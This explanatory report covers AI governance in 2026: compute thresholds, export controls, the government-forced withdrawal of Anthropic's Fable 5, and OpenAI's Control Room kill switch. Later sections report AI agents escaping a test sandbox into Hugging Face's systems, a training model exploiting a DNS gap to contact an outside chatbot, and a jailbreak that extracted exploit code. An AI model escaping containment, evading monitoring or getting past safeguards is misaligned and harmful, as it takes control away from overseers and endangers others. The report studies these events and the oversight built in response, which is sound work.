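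Information about ownership and customers' customers goes well beyond what a bill contains. To comply with the remote-access rule, a data centre may have to ask a software company who its clients are and what it does for them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects some companies to need new contracts, because existing ones may not entitle the data centre to an answer.

### Why thresholds go out of date

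Both the provider schemes and the export rules need a line between ordinary computing and computing that deserves attention. Governments have drawn it in very different places:

| Rule | Threshold | The training example in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, extra duties for developers | 10²⁵ operations in training | Uses 63% of the threshold |
| Executive Order 14110, reporting (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations in training | Uses 6.3% of the threshold |
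| AI Diffusion Rule, small orders without a licence (never enforced) | 26.9 million TPP, about 1,700 H100s | Would take about three and a half months |
| Remote-access rule | 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s | Would take about eight months |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* attributes the estimate of 1,700 chips to the White House. The thresholds in operations measure how much computation went into a model, while TPP measures only how fast the chips could work, whether they train a chatbot, simulate the climate or sit unused.

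A fixed number of operations also loses its meaning as developers find more efficient ways to train. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. After t years, a model trained with T operations is as capable as one that would originally have needed

T × 2ᵗ

operations. After three years, a run just below 10²⁶ would therefore produce a model that would once have needed 8 × 10²⁶. To keep catching models of the same ability, the government would have to lower the threshold to 1.25 × 10²⁵. By then, many more companies could afford such a run, so the number of developers under supervision would keep growing. Egan and Heim anticipated this and asked for regular reviews of the threshold, but a review can only choose between missing capable models and supervising more people.

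Developers can also improve a model without much training of their own. They can use distillation, for example, which trains a model on the answers of a more capable one and so benefits from computation that somebody else paid for. Sara Hooker argued more broadly in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only as a first filter to find models that deserve closer examination.

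That is a sensible use of a compute threshold, because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. A threshold is a much weaker basis for forbidding a training run. The remote-access rule avoids part of this problem because BIS can consider each application individually, but BIS still has to guess what the applicant's customers will do with the chips.

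### What the checks cost other users

In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected their measures to have little effect on competition, because they would apply only to workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Renting 750 H100s for a year at $2.74 an hour each costs about $18 million, at the bottom of that range. But a data centre's operator has to know which customers are restricted before it can add up their use, so it must also question customers who rent far less.

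The rule may also strengthen the largest American providers. In the five countries with the additional restriction, Amazon can bring in chips without that extra licence as long as the reports go to BIS, while a local cloud company generally has to apply. Large companies can also spread legal and record-keeping costs over more customers. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that licensing problems could reduce a data centre's income and the value of the chips that secure its loans. These risks may make it harder for new providers to borrow.

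Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in Asia now have computing power to spare. If Chinese tenants leave, other customers, such as a university in Jakarta, might find chips easier to rent, at least until the lost income discourages companies from building more data centres.

### The expected effect on Chinese labs

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is especially exposed to limits on overseas computing power because it rents its training chips and prefers providers abroad. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a person familiar with its operations said the company expects the time between releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing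 power. This person estimated that its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027.

The estimate is plausible, but it comes from one unnamed person and assumes a complete cut-off. BIS may grant some licences, and Moonshot is trying to rent more chips in Europe, though the rule applies there too. The company didn't respond to the report. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) repeats the forecast, apparently from the same source, so it isn't independent confirmation.

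The rule's effect is hard to isolate. For example, Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026, but the release was delayed. One unnamed person blamed the delay partly on American labs' defences against distillation, and expected the new rule to push the release into early 2027 or later. Since the rule took effect only on 19 November, it can hardly explain why the model was already late. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told VOA that blocking distillation mostly hinders post-training, which slows updates to existing models, while losing rented chips hinders the pretraining of new flagship models.

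The rule will affect some Chinese developers more than others. Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than others, who combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its Ascend chips. Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether the Ascend chips can sustain long training runs, since China still struggles to make enough chips for training.

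Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first, but thinks China's AI industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. In 2023, Egan and Heim made a similar point in arguing against a complete ban. A Chinese company that trains models on Huawei chips in China doesn't need a licence from BIS, and no provider outside China has a record of how much computing power it uses.

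## Who can restrict, withdraw or switch off a model that runs in the cloud?

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so limits on large clusters do little about a model that already exists. What matters then is who holds its weights and who can reach the machines that run it. The leading American models are mostly hosted, which means that the weights stay in data centres and users send in questions and get back answers. Four parties can interrupt this exchange:

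| Party | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Replace the weights, block users, withdraw the model | Run the model without chips, or follow everything customers do with the answers |
| Cloud provider | Cut off the machines, stop reselling the model | Stop the developer from moving to another provider |
| Customer | Restrict its own staff, switch to another model | Keep using a model that the developer has withdrawn |
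| Government | Order companies under its authority to restrict access | Recover copies outside its reach |

The developer has the most direct control, because changing the weights in the data centre changes the model for everyone. OpenAI used this control in April 2025 to replace the version of GPT-4o that flattered users. This control also extends to copies that cloud companies resell. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when the company restored a withdrawn model in July 2026, it first reopened its own service and then had to re-enable the model at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

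A developer can have the power to withdraw a model from a customer but not know enough about how the customer uses it to decide whether to do so. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. He said that a human makes the final decision. His answer doesn't show that Claude contributed to the strike, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

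### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of this control. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the full weights by 27 July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The Rundown AI reported that Amazon released Ergo on 1 December and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. If Amazon found a serious fault in Ergo, it could remove the download and publish a corrected version, but it couldn't make anyone delete a copy they had already downloaded.

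Cutting off chips wouldn't help much either. The 70-billion-weight example takes up 140 gigabytes, so it can run on two H100s, rented for about $5.50 an hour. A Chinese company could run 375 copies of such a model in one foreign data centre without exceeding the 750-chip threshold in the US remote-access rule. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can then work only at certain points in the supply chain.

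Open weights have the corresponding advantage that users can keep them. A hospital with its own copy and its own chips can keep running a model even if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or receives a government order.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners who use it to find and repair security flaws. Both were the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer restrictions. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It couldn't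 reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

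Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also write the code to exploit the one flaw. If Anthropic is right, the withdrawal deprived attackers of very little, since they could have used another model. Anthropic has a great deal at stake, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, and the government has published no evidence against it.

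The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That rule names particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered all foreigners. The letter also treated the use of a hosted model as an export, contrary to Commerce's earlier advice on cloud services.

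The Harvard Law Review notes that a Fable user never sees the weights or the source code, and expects the government to answer that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation. This is a reasonable argument for limiting customers who send millions of questions, but it less clearly justifies cutting off a Canadian who asks for help with a spreadsheet. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

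On 26 June Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and that the customers who depended on the models had no say.

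### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, but did not order it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, then ran further tests, and OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July.

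Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI its approval. A White House official denied this and said that OpenAI had neither needed nor received permission. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had agreed to the process because this seemed the quickest way to a broad release, but that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

Both cases came shortly after President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing new models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly states that it creates no mandatory licensing. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that in October outsiders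 still didn't know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether participating developers may also share their models with foreign governments.

Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a company can hardly treat a government request as optional once it has seen the government withdraw a competitor's product. OpenAI made its concession two weeks after the order to Anthropic, which fits this account. The executive order itself requires no permission, as the White House says, but a company that refuses to cooperate may get a letter like Anthropic's and would then have to comply before arguing in court. That gives officials much of the power of a licensing authority without the published standards or deadlines that a licensing law would normally contain.

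### How OpenAI stops its own models

A developer may also need to stop a model it hasn't released. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke out of their isolated environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

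A second failure followed on 20 September, when a research model in training found a gap in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring software detected the contact, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run didn't stop automatically as planned, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

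The company has since built a system called Control Room. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains how it works:

1. A researcher registers each job and receives an identification number. Jobs in which a model acts as an agent also need an approved safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its number to the software that runs the model.
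3. That software checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission, and produces output only if it does.
4. To halt the job, a researcher or a monitoring system withdraws the permission.

The job's program may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model. This design is sensible because the halt doesn't depend on a program that may be faulty or under the model's influence. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that this already applied to research on frontier models and that OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest.

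Output stops at most 35 seconds after the instruction. The delay arises because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of asking afresh for every request, so a cancelled job can continue until the stored permission expires. Comparing 35 seconds with the two and a half hours in September would be misleading, though, because most of the earlier delay came before anyone decided to stop the run. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of noticing suspicious activity, and gave staff another 30 minutes to establish whether it was a false alarm. If each step takes the full time allowed, the total is

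30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds ≈ 61 minutes

and the switch accounts for about 1% of it. A monitor that can order a halt itself would save much of the hour, at the price of stopping some harmless jobs. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often it has used Control Room or how many of the halts were false alarms.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the switch as one of several layers. Frontier models now train without live internet access, according to a summary in ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The risk rises again when employees start using a finished model, because it may then have access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run it.

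### Why the weights need guarding

Control Room can't stop a stolen copy, because software on a thief's own machines would run without its authorization. A thief also avoids the classifiers that screen a hosted model's answers, and can train the model further until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Just Security adds that a competitor could study stolen weights to develop its own system.

Copying a model also costs far less than training it. The example model cost about $12 million to train, but its weights would fit on an ordinary portable drive, and a 10-gigabit connection could send them in under two minutes. Once weights leak, the developer can do little to contain them. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody posted them online, and takedown requests couldn't remove all the copies.

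*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, contains the best-known recommendations. It lists 38 ways of stealing weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building, and defines five levels of security, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to stop the most capable states. It advises developers to keep the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, give as few people as possible access to them, hire outside experts to attempt a theft, and use confidential computing.

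*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published by Anthropic in May 2025, says the company had more than 100 security controls in place. One requires two people to approve access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that store them. A limit of one megabyte per second, for example, would stretch the theft of a 140-gigabyte file from two minutes to 39 hours, giving security staff time to notice. Text answers are so small that the limit needn't affect users. Anthropic's standard at the time didn't aim to stop states that targeted the company specifically.

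OpenAI reported in August 2026 that it had isolated untrusted code more strictly and cut back permanent access rights in its research systems. Amazon says its employees have no way to log in to its Nitro cloud servers and read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that design in a 2023 review. These measures are much better than nothing, but the companies mostly describe their own defences, and outsiders can't tell how well they would hold up against a determined intelligence service.

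Security also conflicts with reliability. RAND advises keeping few copies of the weights in few places, but a developer that wants its service to survive a fault at one cloud company has to store them with several, and each additional site is another place they could be stolen from. These security measures also don't prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on the original model's outputs.

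### Does concentration make AI safer?

People who favour a few large hosts argue that somebody can monitor, correct and withdraw a hosted model. The events of 2026 support the view that a host can act quickly. Anthropic switched off a model with hundreds of millions of potential users within hours, and later gave all of them the improved classifier at once. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, which would be impossible if the model ran on the customers' own machines. OpenAI's monitoring detected the September breach, although the response was slow.

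The value of a recall depends on how soon others can offer the same abilities. In July 2026, government evaluators judged that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, was comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. A recall might therefore keep a hosted model's new abilities from the public for about six months. That could be long enough to repair the most important software, but the recall would only delay public access to a dangerous ability. The delay may sometimes be shorter, since Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

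The case for concentration is weaker for outside testing. Anyone can test an open-weight model without asking, and CAISI did so with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models. But outsiders can't get a record of how the model behaved during training and inside the company from published weights alone. OpenAI agreed in November to show some of this to four independent groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four organisations can get intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and interviews with staff, depending on what their work requires. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would detect it.

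But the host decides how much the testers see and publish. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of testers but argued that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give them the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the removals affect its conclusions.

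Opponents of concentration worry more about who controls access to a model. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holding back a model that competes with a company in which the president's family has invested. Nobody has shown that either has happened. The evidence for a political motive behind the June export order is circumstantial. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and was fighting the company in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But Anthropic's partner Amazon had reported a real jailbreak, and the government soon restricted OpenAI too, though less severely. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that it is hard to tell safety concerns from hostility. That difficulty is itself a strong objection, because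 a fair procedure would have left a public record of the reasons.

Companies can also abuse their position, or have conflicting interests without abusing it. Amazon was Anthropic's investor, supplier, reseller and competitor when it reported the flaw in Fable. Amazon also lost a product when Fable was withdrawn, so there is no obvious reason to suspect its motives. But a smaller developer might well hesitate to offend a supplier that could hurt it in so many ways.

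Centralised control also means that one decision can cut off every user. At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that the United States' ability to "turn off the switch" overnight would harm both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies. War on the Rocks argues that each unpredictable interruption pushes customers towards Chinese models. In mid-2026, Chinese models already processed about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers choose among many models. This figure doesn't measure the effect of the withdrawal, because OpenRouter is one platform whose users can switch easily, and they had reasons such as price to choose Chinese models before June.

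### Rules for using the switch

Many critics of the June order don't object to the government having the power to restrict models. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law with a transparent and fair procedure, and Amodei had called for protection against political favouritism days before the letter arrived. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a right for Congress to overturn the restrictions. The Atlantic Council recommends that the administration make quick changes, but considers legislation necessary because the next president could easily undo them.

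Such a law would need a way to decide how serious a problem is. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The June jailbreak would score very low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same work. A company that has just lost its best product for nineteen days will naturally prefer a scale that rates its own case as minor, so someone other than the developers should set the final thresholds. Tech Policy Press recommends pairing any compute threshold with tests for dangerous abilities and checks for later training that changes what a model can do.

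Developers can bind themselves in similar ways. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposed that no frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. It admits that such documents can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. OpenAI still approves its own safety cases, so they protect the public only as far as its managers are willing to delay a profitable model.

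Customers can prepare for a withdrawal by testing a second model in advance and keeping their data in a form that both models can use. Running an open-weight model on their own machines gives them the most protection against a sudden cut-off. National Law Review warns American companies that using a Chinese open-weight model can bring export-control risks, which is a reason to expect interest in Ergo. If an open-weight model later proves dangerous, a court order or an act of Congress can't retrieve the copies, so any review has to take place before the developer publishes the weights.
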